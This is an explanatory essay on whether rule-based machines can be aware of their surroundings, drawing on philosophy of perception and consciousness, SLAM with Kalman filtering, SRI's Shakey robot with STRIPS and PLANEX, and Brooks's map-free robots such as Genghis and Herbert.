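# What would count as awareness of surroundings in machines with pre-programmed rules

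## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Pre-programmed rules are instructions and assumptions that a designer fixes before a machine encounters its environment. For example, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner can cross a room containing one chair without touching anything. The robot stores its two coordinates, the direction it faces, and a map that marks the area the chair occupies. A planning program searches for a path to the far door that avoids this area, and a control program turns the wheels to keep the robot on that path. Engineers wrote both programs before the robot entered the room.

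Whether this robot is aware of its surroundings depends on three questions that people tend to argue about all at once. The first is whether a state that a machine uses for navigation, as this robot uses its stored position and map, already amounts to awareness of the world. The second is what failure shows. If the robot drives into an obstacle that nobody planned for, the crash might show that it never had any awareness of the room, or only that its awareness has limits, as a person's does. The third is whether it matters where the robot's rules came from. Humans are also born with some knowledge, or something like knowledge, that they did not learn, so a critic who holds the robot's rules against it has to explain why this unlearned knowledge does not count against humans in the same way.

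Philosophers, biologists and engineers have proposed various criteria for awareness, and the most useful cases test one criterion at a time. A robot that corrects its own map tests whether self-correction is enough for awareness. A blind patient who steers around obstacles tests whether steering well requires being able to say what is there. Newborn chicks help test whether it matters where knowledge comes from, since nobody taught them whatever they know on hatching. Other cases come from insects, driverless cars and thought experiments.

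### Four meanings of "aware"

Ordinary usage gives little help. In *Awareness in robotics*, Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024) start from a dictionary definition of awareness, roughly knowing that something exists or understanding the present situation. They observe that a drone mapping its environment would already seem to qualify. They suspect that the concept involves more, but the eight research projects they review, all funded under the European Innovation Council's "Awareness Inside" call, have no shared account of what else it involves. SymAware, which works on drones and road vehicles, divides awareness of a situation into its current state, other agents' intentions, uncertainty and risk. ASTOUND, which builds chatbots, treats "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" as mostly interchangeable. Two engineers from these projects could therefore agree on how a robot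 works and still disagree about whether it is aware of its surroundings.

The least demanding meaning is functional awareness, which is the ability to take in, store and use information about the surroundings to guide goal-directed action, with no claim about experience. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose a very similar notion so that researchers can assess machines without addressing consciousness. Awareness in their sense comes in degrees, and its spatial part includes abilities such as map-building. They require an ability to work reliably across different rooms, lighting and obstacles, so one successful trip past the chair would not be enough.

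Other roboticists require more for awareness. In *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI* (2024), Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues set six conditions for a system to be aware of X. It must have access to information about X, attend to X and filter out distractions, integrate the information into a model, act in response, stay coherent with its earlier decisions, and be able to justify those decisions with verifiable data. The chair robot has no program for giving reasons, so it fails the last condition. A cat would fail it too, though Abbo and colleagues restrict their definition to machines. They defend the condition on grounds of safety and accountability, so it seems more like something people need from a robot than a test of whether the robot registers the chair.

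The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a different requirement, that the system perceive the chair as an object at a place in the world beyond its sensors. According to an essay on his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge separates perception from the mere registration of sensory information. An amoeba registers light, and a biologist can explain its reaction wholly or largely by what strikes its surface. To explain a perceptual state, one has to mention what the state represents and whether it does so accurately. Burge's *Perception* also distinguishes perceptual representation from representation in the sense used in information theory, so a reliable correlation between a scanner reading and a chair would not be enough for him.

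Suppose a cruder robot's only rule is to turn left whenever its scanner reading drops below 30 cm. It uses information about its surroundings to avoid the chair, but the readings explain every turn without any mention of a chair. The robot with the map is harder to classify. Its stored patch can mark the chair in the wrong place, and the patch stays where it is while the readings change. This at least resembles perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive a thing as having the same size, shape or position while the stimulation it causes changes. Burge treats constancy as the mark of perception. He counts among his opponents Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who tie accuracy to biological function, so that a sensory state is accurate when it helps the organism do what it needs to do. On that view there is no sharp break between the amoeba and the eye, and presumably none between the two robots.

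Even if the robot perceives the chair, it remains an open question what it can do with that perception. Block (1995) argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that the word "consciousness" covers several concepts and that people reason badly when they confuse them. One is access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient, but Block does not require the speech condition, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states.

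In the chair robot, the chair's position might go only to the path planner. The robot then steers well, but no part of it can use the position to conclude that somebody has been in the room or that the chair could prop the door open. An engineer could add a general reasoning program and pass the position to that as well. Even then, Meertens and colleagues see a difference between Block's notion, which concerns information available to a subject, and functional awareness, which does not require a unified subject.

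Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define the term without circularity, so he gives examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Asking whether the robot is phenomenally conscious of the chair means asking whether there is anything it is like for the robot when the chair comes into range. Block thinks one can coherently imagine a robot that is computationally identical to a person, and so reasons and talks about chairs as a person would, but has no experience, though he calls the example very controversial. Functionalists, who define mental states by the role they play in a system, hold that anything with the same functions as a brain should be conscious.

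The distinction is still disputed thirty years later. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that access and phenomenality are two conditions that every conscious state must meet, and that Block was wrong to treat them as two types of consciousness. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), replies that one can restate Block's view just as easily in terms of conditions, and that defining consciousness to include access assumes an answer to a question researchers are still investigating. Phillips seems right about the definitions. The dispute matters less for the robot than one might expect, since even Mudrik and colleagues hold that an AI system could have access to its internal states without being conscious.

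Block finds it conceivable that brain damage could destroy an animal's reasoning and rational control of action but leave its experience intact. So the four meanings also aren't successive levels, with experience as the highest and dependent on the other three.

### What the robot stores

Much of the argument depends on what happens inside the robot between sensing and moving. An internal state is any variable that the system keeps from one moment to the next and that affects what it does. Even a cleaning robot that stores the direction of its last turn, so that it can turn the other way next time, has an internal state, though that state doesn't represent anything in the room.

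A world model is an internal state whose parts stand for things in the surroundings and which the system can use to work out what would happen. The map with the chair on it is a world model if, before the robot moves, the planner can test a path on the map and find that it would end in a collision. If the robot had no program for running such tests, the same map would only record where things are.

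World models differ in how much a machine can infer from them. Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *From SLAM to Situational Awareness*, adopt Endsley's 1990s definition of situational awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. A robot that only perceives measures distances to surfaces. A robot that also comprehends might label one of those surfaces as a chair, which people sit on and push about. If it can also project, it could predict that a person walking towards the chair is about to pull it into the robot's path.

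Engineers can supply a ready-made map, but often the robot must build its own. This is difficult because the robot needs to know its own position to put the chair on the map, and it needs a map to find its position. Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, is the family of methods for doing both together. A classic version, used in *Implementation 2D EKF-Based Simultaneous Localisation and Mapping for Mobile Robot* (2019), relies on a statistical procedure called the extended Kalman filter and repeats three steps. First, the robot predicts its new position from the movement it has just made. Next, it observes landmarks, compares its measurements of those already on the map with what it expected from the predicted position, and corrects its estimates. Finally, it adds any landmarks missing from the map.

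In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, the robot's position and the positions of all the landmarks form a single list of numbers, and the filter updates the whole list at once. An example along a straight line shows what this does. The robot's estimate puts it at 0 m and a chair leg at 3 m. It drives forward 1 m by its wheel counters, so the predicted distance to the leg is 2 m, but the scanner measures 2.05 m. The extra 5 cm might come from a wheel that slipped, from an error in the map or from noise in the scanner. The rule for correcting each estimate is

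corrected estimate = predicted estimate + gain × (measured distance − predicted distance),

where the gain depends on how uncertain each quantity is. Suppose the errors are unrelated and the variances of the robot's position, the chair's position and the scanner reading stand in the ratio 2:2:1. The gain is then −0.4 for the robot and +0.4 for the chair. The robot's position moves back 2 cm to 0.98 m, the chair leg moves out 2 cm to 3.02 m, and the last centimetre counts as noise. The correction also links the two estimates. If a later sighting of the door shows that the robot was further forward, the filter shifts the chair forward too.

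The textbook's version assumes that every landmark is static. That assumption comes from the designers rather than from the robot's scans. If somebody pushes the chair while the scanner is pointing elsewhere, the basic filter will still attribute the discrepancy partly to the robot's position and partly to the map, and its estimates of both will be wrong.

### Unforeseen instances and unforeseen kinds

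Nobody can list in advance everything a robot will run into, so every robot with pre-programmed rules eventually meets surprises. An unforeseen instance is a surprise of a kind the rules already cover. For example, someone might leave a chair in a doorway where no programmer expected one. The scanner detects the chair, the mapping program marks the spot as occupied, and the planner finds another way out or stops.

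An unforeseen kind is a surprise for which the rules have no category and no response. Suppose the robot's map allows only the labels "occupied" and "free". A workman has taken up some floorboards, and the scanner, which sweeps parallel to the floor, gets no echo from the hole, so the program marks the patch as free and the robot drives in. A better scanner alone would not prevent this, because the program has no label for missing floor.

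Whether an unexpected object is a new instance of a known kind or a new kind altogether depends on the robot's rules as much as on the object. A wheelchair is an instance of a known kind for a robot with a rule about anything solid, but a new kind for one whose rules name each permitted item of furniture. Some crashes have more to do with sensors than with rules. Bavle and colleagues note that laser scanners degrade on transparent and reflective surfaces, so a robot with an adequate rule for tables may still hit a glass one. Meertens and colleagues, following Firestone, separate competence, the underlying knowledge a system has, from performance, its use of that knowledge on one occasion. A crash is a fact about performance, so inferring a gap in competence from it requires further argument, and inferring a lack of awareness requires even more.

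### "Innate" and "a priori"

Comparing programmed rules with inborn knowledge can lead to confusion between "innate" and "a priori". Something is innate if an organism has it without having learned it, whereas philosophers call something a priori if it can be justified independently of experience. Something can be one without being the other. A pupil learns Pythagoras' theorem at school, so her knowledge of it is not innate, but the theorem can be justified a priori because its proof does not rely on measuring triangles. An animal might hatch already expecting that solid things do not pass through one another. That expectation would be innate but not a priori, because only experience of the world could show that it was correct.

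People who speak of a machine's "a priori rules" often mean only that someone supplied the rules in advance. For example, a robot may be programmed to assume that landmarks stay put. This assumption resembles something innate, since the robot had it before its first scan, but its justification is empirical. People know from experience that walls and heavy furniture mostly stay put. Calling the assumption a priori can mislead people into thinking that it is as certain as a theorem, or that it isn't based on experience because the robot had none when it was programmed.

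Inborn principles may also differ from programmed ones in form. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that a visual system follows certain principles when it turns patterns of light into perceptions of objects, but doesn't represent those principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. Some of a robot's rules, by contrast, are explicit statements that an engineer can read. But the assumption that landmarks stay put may appear in the filter's program only as a zero where a term for their movement would go.

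## Shakey, a robot that corrected its own map

Shakey was a real robot that worked much like the imaginary one in the room with the chair. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed it between 1966 and 1972. It could plan a task, drive through several rooms to carry it out, and revise its stored description of those rooms when the description was wrong. SRI's web page *Shakey the Robot* calls it the first mobile robot able to "perceive and reason about its surroundings". DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, from the US defence research agency that helped fund the work, says only that it was the first with enough artificial intelligence to navigate a set of rooms on its own. Someone could accept DARPA's claim and still doubt SRI's. The best evidence for SRI's claim comes from cases where the robot's stored description was wrong.

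Self-correction was one of the project's aims from the start. In its funding proposal of December 1965, reproduced on Cyberneticzoo's web page *1967 – "Shakey"*, SRI wanted machines that could build internal models of their environment from sensory information and then devise their own experiments to test those models.

### The vehicle, the rooms and the model

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the most useful parts of the project's technical reports. Shakey had a motor-driven wheel on each side, and a movable head that held a television camera and a rangefinder. Seven touch sensors, which the team called cat whiskers, stuck out around the body. The robot had no arm, so it moved things by driving against them with a push bar. A radio link connected it to a separate computer, which ran the programs for planning and vision.

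The seven rooms were real but carefully arranged. They had eight doors and held a few large boxes and wedges. When the team first set up the rooms, they painted these objects a uniform red, grey or white, so that the camera could pick out the edges and the surfaces would still reflect light to the rangefinder. They chose floor tiles without detectable markings, put a dark moulding along the bottom of the walls, and used lighting that almost eliminated shadows.

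The robot's model of these rooms was a list of logical statements. *Research and Applications*, a 1971 report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, prints all 170 statements for one set of experiments. AT(ROBOT,7,5) gives the robot's coordinates in feet, and DAT(ROBOT,0.1,0.1) gives the probable error in each coordinate. INROOM(BOX1,RCLK) means that box 1 is in the room with a clock on the wall. According to Nilsson, the model allowed for five classes of thing: doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot. Each object had a position and a radius, so the route-planning program treated every box as a circle.

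The list could also contain general statements, such as "an object can be in only one place at a time," and either/or statements, such as "the box is in either this room or that one." A theorem-proving program could draw conclusions from all of these.

Shakey estimated its position by counting the steps of its motors, and a program increased the recorded probable error after every movement. When this error passed a set limit, the robot photographed a nearby landmark such as a doorjamb, calculated its position from the picture, and replaced the old estimate. The program treated the landmark's position on the map as correct and adjusted only the robot's position, whereas the Kalman filter in the chair example adjusts both.

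### An action as a change to the model

A planning program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) worked out sequences of actions. For each action, the programmers supplied a routine that drove the motors and a description of how the action would change the model. The description included preconditions, which were statements that had to be true before the robot could perform the action. It also included a delete list of statements that might no longer be true afterwards and an add list of statements that the action should make true.

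Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give this description of going through a door:

- Action: GOTHRU(d, r1, r2), in which the robot goes through door d from room r1 into room r2.
- Preconditions: INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2).
- Delete: INROOM(ROBOT, $), where $ stands for any room.
- Add: INROOM(ROBOT, r2).

Suppose the robot is in room R1 and door D1 leads to room R2. Both preconditions of GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) are true. STRIPS removes the statement that the robot is in R1, adds the statement that it is in R2, and leaves every other statement alone. The boxes stay where they were in the model because their positions are not on the delete list. This was a practical answer to the frame problem, which is how a system determines which of its beliefs a change affects. The example is simplified for teaching, and the version in Fikes and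 colleagues' experiments also requires the door to be open and the robot to be next to it.

STRIPS builds a plan by working back from the goal. If the goal is to have a box in R1 and the only box, BOX1, is in R2, the program looks for an action that would add the statement INROOM(BOX1, R1). Pushing the box through D1 would add it, but the robot has to be in R2 to push, so the program looks for an action that would put it there and finds GOTHRU. The plan is to go through D1 and push BOX1 back through it. Before the robot moves, STRIPS computes what the rooms would be like after each step, so Shakey's list of statements qualifies as a world model and not just a record of where things are.

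All this was slow. On the first of five test problems, which was to push two boxes together and go into the next room, STRIPS took two minutes and five seconds to find a plan of four actions.

### How the robot chose its next step

A logically correct plan can still fail in a real room. Wheels slip, boxes slide off the push bar, and people leave doors closed. A program called PLANEX therefore supervised each plan as the robot carried it out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how it worked.

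For each point in the plan, PLANEX had a set of requirements, which Fikes calls a kernel. It contains everything that must be true at that point if the remaining steps are to achieve the goal. The program works the kernels out from the end of the plan backwards. After the last step, the requirements are simply the statements that prove the goal. Before any earlier step, the rule is

requirements before step i = preconditions of step i + (requirements before step i+1 − statements that step i adds).

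For the plan to fetch BOX1, this gives three sets of requirements:

| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Before going through D1 | The robot is in R1, BOX1 is in R2, and D1 connects the rooms |
| Before pushing BOX1 back | The robot is in R2, BOX1 is in R2, and D1 connects the rooms |
| At the end | BOX1 is in R1 |

The robot's being in R2 doesn't appear in the top row, because going through the door is what brings it about.

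After every action, PLANEX starts with the last set of requirements and works backwards until it finds one that the current model satisfies. If that is the last set, the task is finished. Otherwise the robot performs the step that follows that set. If the push fails and BOX1 is still in R2 with the robot, the second row still applies and the robot pushes again. If the model now includes the statement that BOX1 is in R1, the robot stops, no matter who moved the box. If the robot ends up in a third room, no row applies. PLANEX then calls STRIPS to find a new plan that would make any one of the rows true, since a step or two will often get the robot back onto the original plan.

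PLANEX makes all these comparisons with the model, never with the room. If someone moves BOX1 while the camera is pointing elsewhere, PLANEX carries on as before until one of the robot's action routines detects the change and rewrites a statement in the model.

### The misplaced box

Fikes shows how the programs work together with an example in which the model contains three mistakes. The task is to push three boxes together, with B2 next to both B1 and B3. The robot starts in room R1 with B1 and B2, and B3 is in room R2. The model places B1 some way from B2, but the two are already side by side. It also omits another box, B5, and lists door D1, between R1 and R2, as open when it is closed.

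From this faulty model STRIPS produces a plan that would work if the model were right:

1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go into R2.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 into R1.
6. Push B3 to B2.

The robot sets off for the place where the model has B1 and runs into B5. The routine for going to an object backs the robot up a short distance, photographs whatever it hit, and adds a description of it to the model. PLANEX then repeats its search. Nothing the plan requires has changed, so it selects step 1 again. The model now includes B5, so the route-planner plots a path around it.

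The robot reaches the spot where B1 should be and touches nothing. It takes a picture of the area, and the routine corrects the position of B1, so the model now shows B1 next to B2. On its next search, PLANEX finds that the requirements for step 3 are satisfied, so the robot never performs step 2, the push. The ordinary search from the end of the plan skips a step whenever its result is already in the model, so nobody had to write a special rule for this.

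At door D1 the robot finds the door closed, and the routine updates the door's status. Every remaining set of requirements the robot could otherwise have met includes an open D1, so the search fails and STRIPS has to plan again. It finds a route through a third room, R3, using doors D2 and D3. The robot takes this route to R2, pushes B3 back the same way into R1, and then returns to the original plan, where only step 6 remains. Once B3 is next to B2, the task is complete.

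### What SRI actually ran

Fikes calls this an "anticipated scenario", so it is a prediction of how the programs would behave. The NASA report also describes experiments that were still being planned. In the first, someone types an instruction to block a door of the clock room with box 2. The robot's route goes through what the team called the mystery room. While it is in there, the experimenters put a new box in front of the door it is about to use.

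A picture shows that something is in the way. A second vision program calculates the object's size and position, names it BOX3, and adds to the model that BOX3 is blocking the door. It also labels the box pushable, "perhaps optimistically", as Raphael and colleagues admit. STRIPS does not have to make a new plan, because it has stored the original one in a general form with blanks for the rooms and doors. PLANEX fills the blanks with different doors, and the robot reaches the clock room by another route.

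SRI did run such an experiment. Fikes and colleagues report that the robot entered a second room, found a box blocking the door to a third, and went around through a fourth. They say a report and a film document the experiment. The film is evidently SRI's *Shakey* (1972), subtitled *An Experiment in Robot Planning and Learning*. So there is good evidence that Shakey could revise its model and its route when a box blocked its way. The evidence for the bump, the misplaced box and the closed door in the 1971 example is Fikes's account of how he designed the programs.

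A more dramatic story comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which Cyberneticzoo also reproduces. Darrach wrote that if somebody moved a platform while Shakey was pushing a ramp towards it, the robot would find the platform again and carry on. One of the SRI scientists told him that it felt like being hunted by an intelligent machine. The story is weak evidence, however. Darrach describes Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, whereas Raphael and colleagues say that it moved very slowly. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a set of recollections by people who knew the project, Peter Hart remarks that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate", and Edward Feigenbaum doubts that the robot covered a kilometre in its whole working life.

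### Correction as a mark of awareness

Shakey's model could be wrong about the rooms, which is probably the best reason to think that Shakey was aware of them. In Fikes's example, the model's statement that door D1 is open is false long before the robot gets near the door. An explanation of what happens has to mention both that the model represents the door as open, which is why the robot drives to it, and that the door is closed, which is why the plan fails. The cruder robot with the single left-turn rule has no state that can be mistaken in this way. Shakey also uses the difference between true and false statements, since its routines replace a false one, which changes what the robot does next.

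This comes close to what Burge requires of perception, though not all of Shakey's statements came from its sensors. Nilsson's collection describes a command the experimenters used to type statements into the model. If someone had typed in that D1 was open, the mistake would be more like believing a wrong report than misperceiving a door. The entry for B5 is a better example of perception, because the robot got B5's position from a picture it took.

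The corrected statements also remain useful when the things they describe are out of range. When the robot leaves R1 to fetch B3, the model still places B1 next to B2, and PLANEX relies on this several steps later. A robot with no stored record of B1 would have to go back and check, which is a reason to give robots such models despite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's later objection to using them at all.

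Shakey also used its model for more than steering. In the earlier example, only a path planner used the chair's position. In Shakey, the planning program, the theorem prover and the action routines all drew on a single list of statements, and an experimenter could type a query to have the computer print, say, everything in a given room. This goes some way towards Block's conditions for access consciousness, since the same content was used in reasoning and in controlling action, and could be printed on request. It doesn't settle whether there was a subject to whom the information was available, and it gives no reason to think Shakey had experiences.

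The robot's response to surprise was written in advance. Backing up, taking a picture and adding an object to the model were all steps in a program, and a critic might count that against its awareness. But the programmers had provided only for collisions in general, and the robot had to find out from the room that there was a box at B5's position. People and other animals also seem to have ready-made reactions to bumping into things, so if having a prepared response ruled out awareness, it would rule it out for them too. Raphael and colleagues themselves likened routines such as PUSH and GO TO to built-in animal abilities such as walking and eating.

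It counts for more, I think one could fairly say, that the robot sometimes gathered information before acting on it.

 

Hart describes the routine for going through a door as a list of conditions, each with an action attached. The program runs down the list, performs the action for the first condition that applies, and starts again from the top:

- In front of the door, and the door is open: drive through.
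- Near the door, and the door is open: line up with it.
- Near the door, and its status is unknown: photograph it.
- The door is closed: stop and return a failure.
- Otherwise: drive to a point near the door.

The third line makes the robot take a picture because the model lacks a fact. This is a modest version of what the 1965 proposal called for, an experiment to improve the model, although the programmers had decided in advance when the robot would perform it.

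### Mistakes the robot would not have found

The corrections in Fikes's example depend on the task. The robot discovers B5 because B5 is in its path, and it discovers that B1 is elsewhere because it goes to fetch B1. If the model instead contained a box that somebody had taken away, the route-planner would send the robot around the empty patch of floor, and the robot wouldn't discover the mistake unless a picture taken for some other purpose happened to include the patch. Shakey could keep avoiding the missing box even if every program worked as its designers intended.

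The designers also restricted where the robot would look for new objects. In the NASA experiments, the model listed the contents of every room as known except those of the mystery room. Raphael and colleagues explain that new objects could turn up only there, and the programs used this assumption to decide when to take pictures. If the experimenters had put the extra box in the clock room, the robot would probably have found it with its whiskers, and a reflex would have stopped the wheels. But people could leave new objects in any room they could enter, and the robot had no way to revise its assumption.

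A person standing in the mystery room would have been a harder test than a box. The vision programs suited flat, evenly painted surfaces, so they might well have failed on a pair of legs. If they had worked, the robot would have added the person to its model as another object, with a name, a position, a radius and the label "pushable". It might then have tried to push the person. If the person stood firm, the push bar would have registered hard contact and the robot would have backed away six inches. If the person walked off, the model would still have shown them where they had stood, since the programs assumed that objects generally move only when the robot pushes them.

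STRIPS also could not have predicted where the person would go, because its action descriptions covered only things the robot itself might do. Under Endsley's definition of situational awareness, Shakey could project the effects of its own actions but not anyone else's.

Spilt water is closer to a kind of thing the team had not foreseen. The whiskers would have passed over a puddle, and the camera might not have picked it up if the water was clear. A dark puddle could have produced an edge in the picture of the floor, which the team had chosen for having no markings, and the robot might then have added a nonexistent box to its model. If the wheels had slipped, the robot would have used its next picture of a doorjamb to correct its position. Its model would still have contained nothing about the wet floor, so it could have driven through the same puddle on its way back.

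Shakey therefore had functional awareness of boxes, doors and walls in one specially prepared set of rooms, which is a narrow range by the standard of Meertens and colleagues. Correcting individual statements did not widen that range. According to Nilsson's collection, the team had deliberately left the vocabulary for describing objects incomplete and planned to add terms as their experiments required them, so the team would have had to supply a term for "wet" or "alive".

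The robot's rules about its own actions were equally fixed. Fikes and colleagues wanted a system that could detect when an action repeatedly failed to have one of its listed effects, then remove that effect from the action's description, tighten the preconditions, or change the routine that drove the motors, but they offered no algorithm for this. If wedges had kept slipping off the push bar, Shakey could have recorded where each one ended up, but STRIPS would have kept making plans that assumed every push would succeed.

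## Brooks's map-free robots and the digger wasp

Shakey could keep avoiding a box that somebody had taken away, because the box was still in its model. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building robots that had no central model to go out of date. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers then thought that a mobile robot needed three systems: one to turn sensor readings into a world model, one to plan, and one to execute the plan. Shakey's vision programs, STRIPS, and PLANEX fit that description fairly well. Brooks instead used layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce their own behaviour, such as standing up or moving away from anything close.

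Brooks's robots test whether a machine needs a map to be aware of its surroundings. A much older experiment on digger wasps, which philosophers often cite as proof of mindless routine, tests whether an animal that keeps repeating the same actions must be unaware of its surroundings.

### Eight layers of a walking robot

*A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis, a six-legged robot about 35 cm long that weighed 1 kg. Each leg had one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to lift it. The robot could roughly measure the force on each motor and how far its body was tilting. It also had two whiskers at the front and six infrared sensors that detected warm things moving ahead.

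The control system was a network of 57 small units. Each unit had some timers and a few registers, which are slots that hold a number. When a message arrived or a timer ran out, the unit followed a fixed rule. Brooks added the units in eight stages and never changed the earlier ones, so the robot worked after every stage.

| Layer | What it senses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing | Nothing | Holds each leg in a set position |
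| 2. Simple walking | Only the positions the legs have been told to take | Raises the legs in sequence and moves the body forward |
| 3. Force balancing | Force on the lifting motors | Eases a foot back up if it presses too hard on something |
| 4. Leg lifting | Force on the swinging motors | Lifts a leg higher on its next step if something obstructed it |
| 5. Whiskers | Contact at the front | Lifts the front leg on that side higher on its next step |
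| 6. Pitch stabilisation | Forward or backward tilt | Switches off force balancing in some legs when the tilt is steep |
| 7. Prowling | Infrared movement | Lets the robot walk only for a short time after something moves nearby |
| 8. Steered prowling | Direction of the movement | Turns the robot towards it |

The second layer makes the robot walk, though none of its units contains a description of walking. One unit adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and sends every leg the same small correction until the total is zero. When a leg rises, a reflex swings it forward, say by 10 degrees, and stops the corrections from reaching it. The swing raises the total from zero to +10, so the other five legs each swing back 2 degrees. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward. Another reflex then lowers the raised leg. The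 robot needs only one more unit, which controls when the legs rise. In one version, this unit raises three legs at once every 1.2 seconds.

A newer layer can override an older one in two ways. In inhibition, a new unit blocks the messages on an existing wire. In suppression, it blocks them and sends its own messages in their place, which the receiving unit treats as if they came from the usual source. Either effect lasts only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so the older layer takes over again unless the new unit keeps sending messages.

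The sixth layer shows why a designer would want this. When the body tips forward, the front legs carry more weight. The force-balancing units then lift those feet as though they had landed on a rock, which makes the robot tip further. The pitch units therefore inhibit force balancing in those legs. When Brooks had the robot walk over a single obstacle 5 cm high, the standard deviation of its pitch readings was 3.6 with simple walking, 2.3 with force balancing and 1.9 with the pitch units added.

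This network has no map because no unit needs one. When a person walks slowly past on the left, the steering unit shortens the backward swing of the left legs by writing a number into their registers. The left legs push less than the right ones, so the robot turns left and follows. Nothing in the network represents the person or records where the robot is. Even the two motors of a single leg get their commands from different parts of the network. If two layers send conflicting commands, the wiring determines which one reaches the motor, so the robot never has to combine its sensor readings into one picture.

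### "The world is its own best model"

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) makes the general case for building robots this way. He writes that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs to sense the right parts of it often enough. Brooks also thinks that no single description of a room suits every task. A list of boxes, bananas and what is above what can help a monkey reach the bananas, but not decide whether they are rotten. He adds that systems built on stored symbols run into the frame problem, which STRIPS handled with its delete lists. A robot that looks again doesn't need to work out what has stayed the same.

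His group's robot Herbert took this furthest. It wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks, though the modules that produced its behaviour did not communicate internally. A laser system found a can and turned the robot until its arm faced the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and started the reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert would grasp it and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

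Herbert had no expectations about the can that could turn out to be false. Presumably, this also meant that its hand would have closed on a pen or a finger. Herbert could look again only at things within range of its sensors, so it could not have rechecked a can in another room.

Brooks did not rule out maps altogether. Another of his group's robots, Toto, had twelve sonars and a compass, and could recognise landmarks such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter. Each time it reached a new landmark, an unused unit in its network became the unit for that place and formed links with the units for neighbouring places. A unit became more active when its landmark matched where the robot seemed to be. If somebody pressed a button to send Toto to a place, activity spread through the links from that place's unit and guided the robot at each landmark along the way. Brooks says that Toto has both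 a map and a sense of where it is on the map, but it has no central list, like Shakey's, for other programs to consult.

Audiences often told Brooks that his robots would do the wrong thing if somebody changed their environment in some particular way. He called this habit of testing a system on obscure cases "puzzlitis". He argued that such cases rarely arise in practice, and that the extra programming needed to solve them makes a robot less robust overall. He also thought it unfair to dismiss elephants as having no intelligence worth studying because they don't play chess. These are good arguments about how to build a useful robot, but weaker ones about what the robot is aware of, since an unlikely case can still show what a system registers and what it ignores.

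### Gat on what a stored state predicts

Erann Gat, a roboticist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, took a position between Shakey's designers and Brooks. In *On the Role of Stored Internal State in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Gat (1993) argues that memory causes trouble for robots because stored states contain implicit predictions. The robot in the room with the chair has stored a chair leg's position as 3.02 m. If it steers by that number, it is in effect predicting that the leg will still be there when it arrives. If somebody has moved the chair 10 cm before then, the prediction is false and the robot may hit the leg.

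Gat's remedy is to store information only about predictable things. One way to do this is to keep the information abstract. For example, "The way out is through the far door" remains true when people move the furniture. The robot can use this information to decide where to go, but it should rely on its sensors for immediate control of its wheels, because they can detect a chair that has been moved. It also needs a way to detect failures and recover from them, because somebody might lock the far door. Gat reports that a system built on these principles controlled real and simulated robots in complex navigation tasks.

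By this reasoning, even Genghis makes predictions. When a whisker touches something, a register stores a greater height for that leg's next lift. Raising the leg helps only if the obstacle is still there when the foot swings forward. But a full cycle of steps takes 2.4 seconds and the register resets after one step, so the obstacle has little time to move.

Gat was advising engineers, but his point also applies to awareness. Shakey's record of an open door could be wrong because it implied something about a door the robot was not looking at. A robot that stores nothing avoids such mistakes, but none of its internal states are about anything beyond the range of its sensors. A robot that keeps track of absent things therefore risks being misled, and Gat in effect advises taking that risk only where it is likely to be worthwhile.

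### Awareness without a map

Genghis has very limited functional awareness. It takes in information about an obstacle, stores it for one step, and uses it to get its foot over. It did this on rough ground that nobody had mapped, whereas Shakey needed painted boxes and a carefully chosen floor. Meertens and colleagues look for abilities that work reliably across different conditions, and by that standard Genghis may do better than Shakey at the few things it can do.

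Genghis's awareness does not extend to anything out of range. If the person it is following steps behind a cupboard, the infrared signal stops, and the robot stops soon after. Genghis has no state that could represent the person as being behind the cupboard, whereas Shakey's model could represent a box in another room.

It is also doubtful that Genghis perceives the person as a thing in the world, which Burge requires. The steering unit responds to a moving source of infrared, so one can explain every turn without mentioning a person. The same is true of a robot with a camera that Brooks describes. One visual routine tracked a blob in the image, another detected motion, and the program switched between them whenever one failed. The robot reliably followed a black bin dragged on a string, a pink plastic flamingo, and a mug moved by hand. Brooks says the program contained no notion of an identifiable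 object, although an observer would have said the robot was following one.

A map would not necessarily enable Genghis to perceive objects. An animal could have the perceptual constancy that Burge looks for, and see a mug as the same size near and far, without storing the layout of the room. So Genghis can't keep track of absent things because it lacks a map, but its apparent failure to perceive objects has a different cause.

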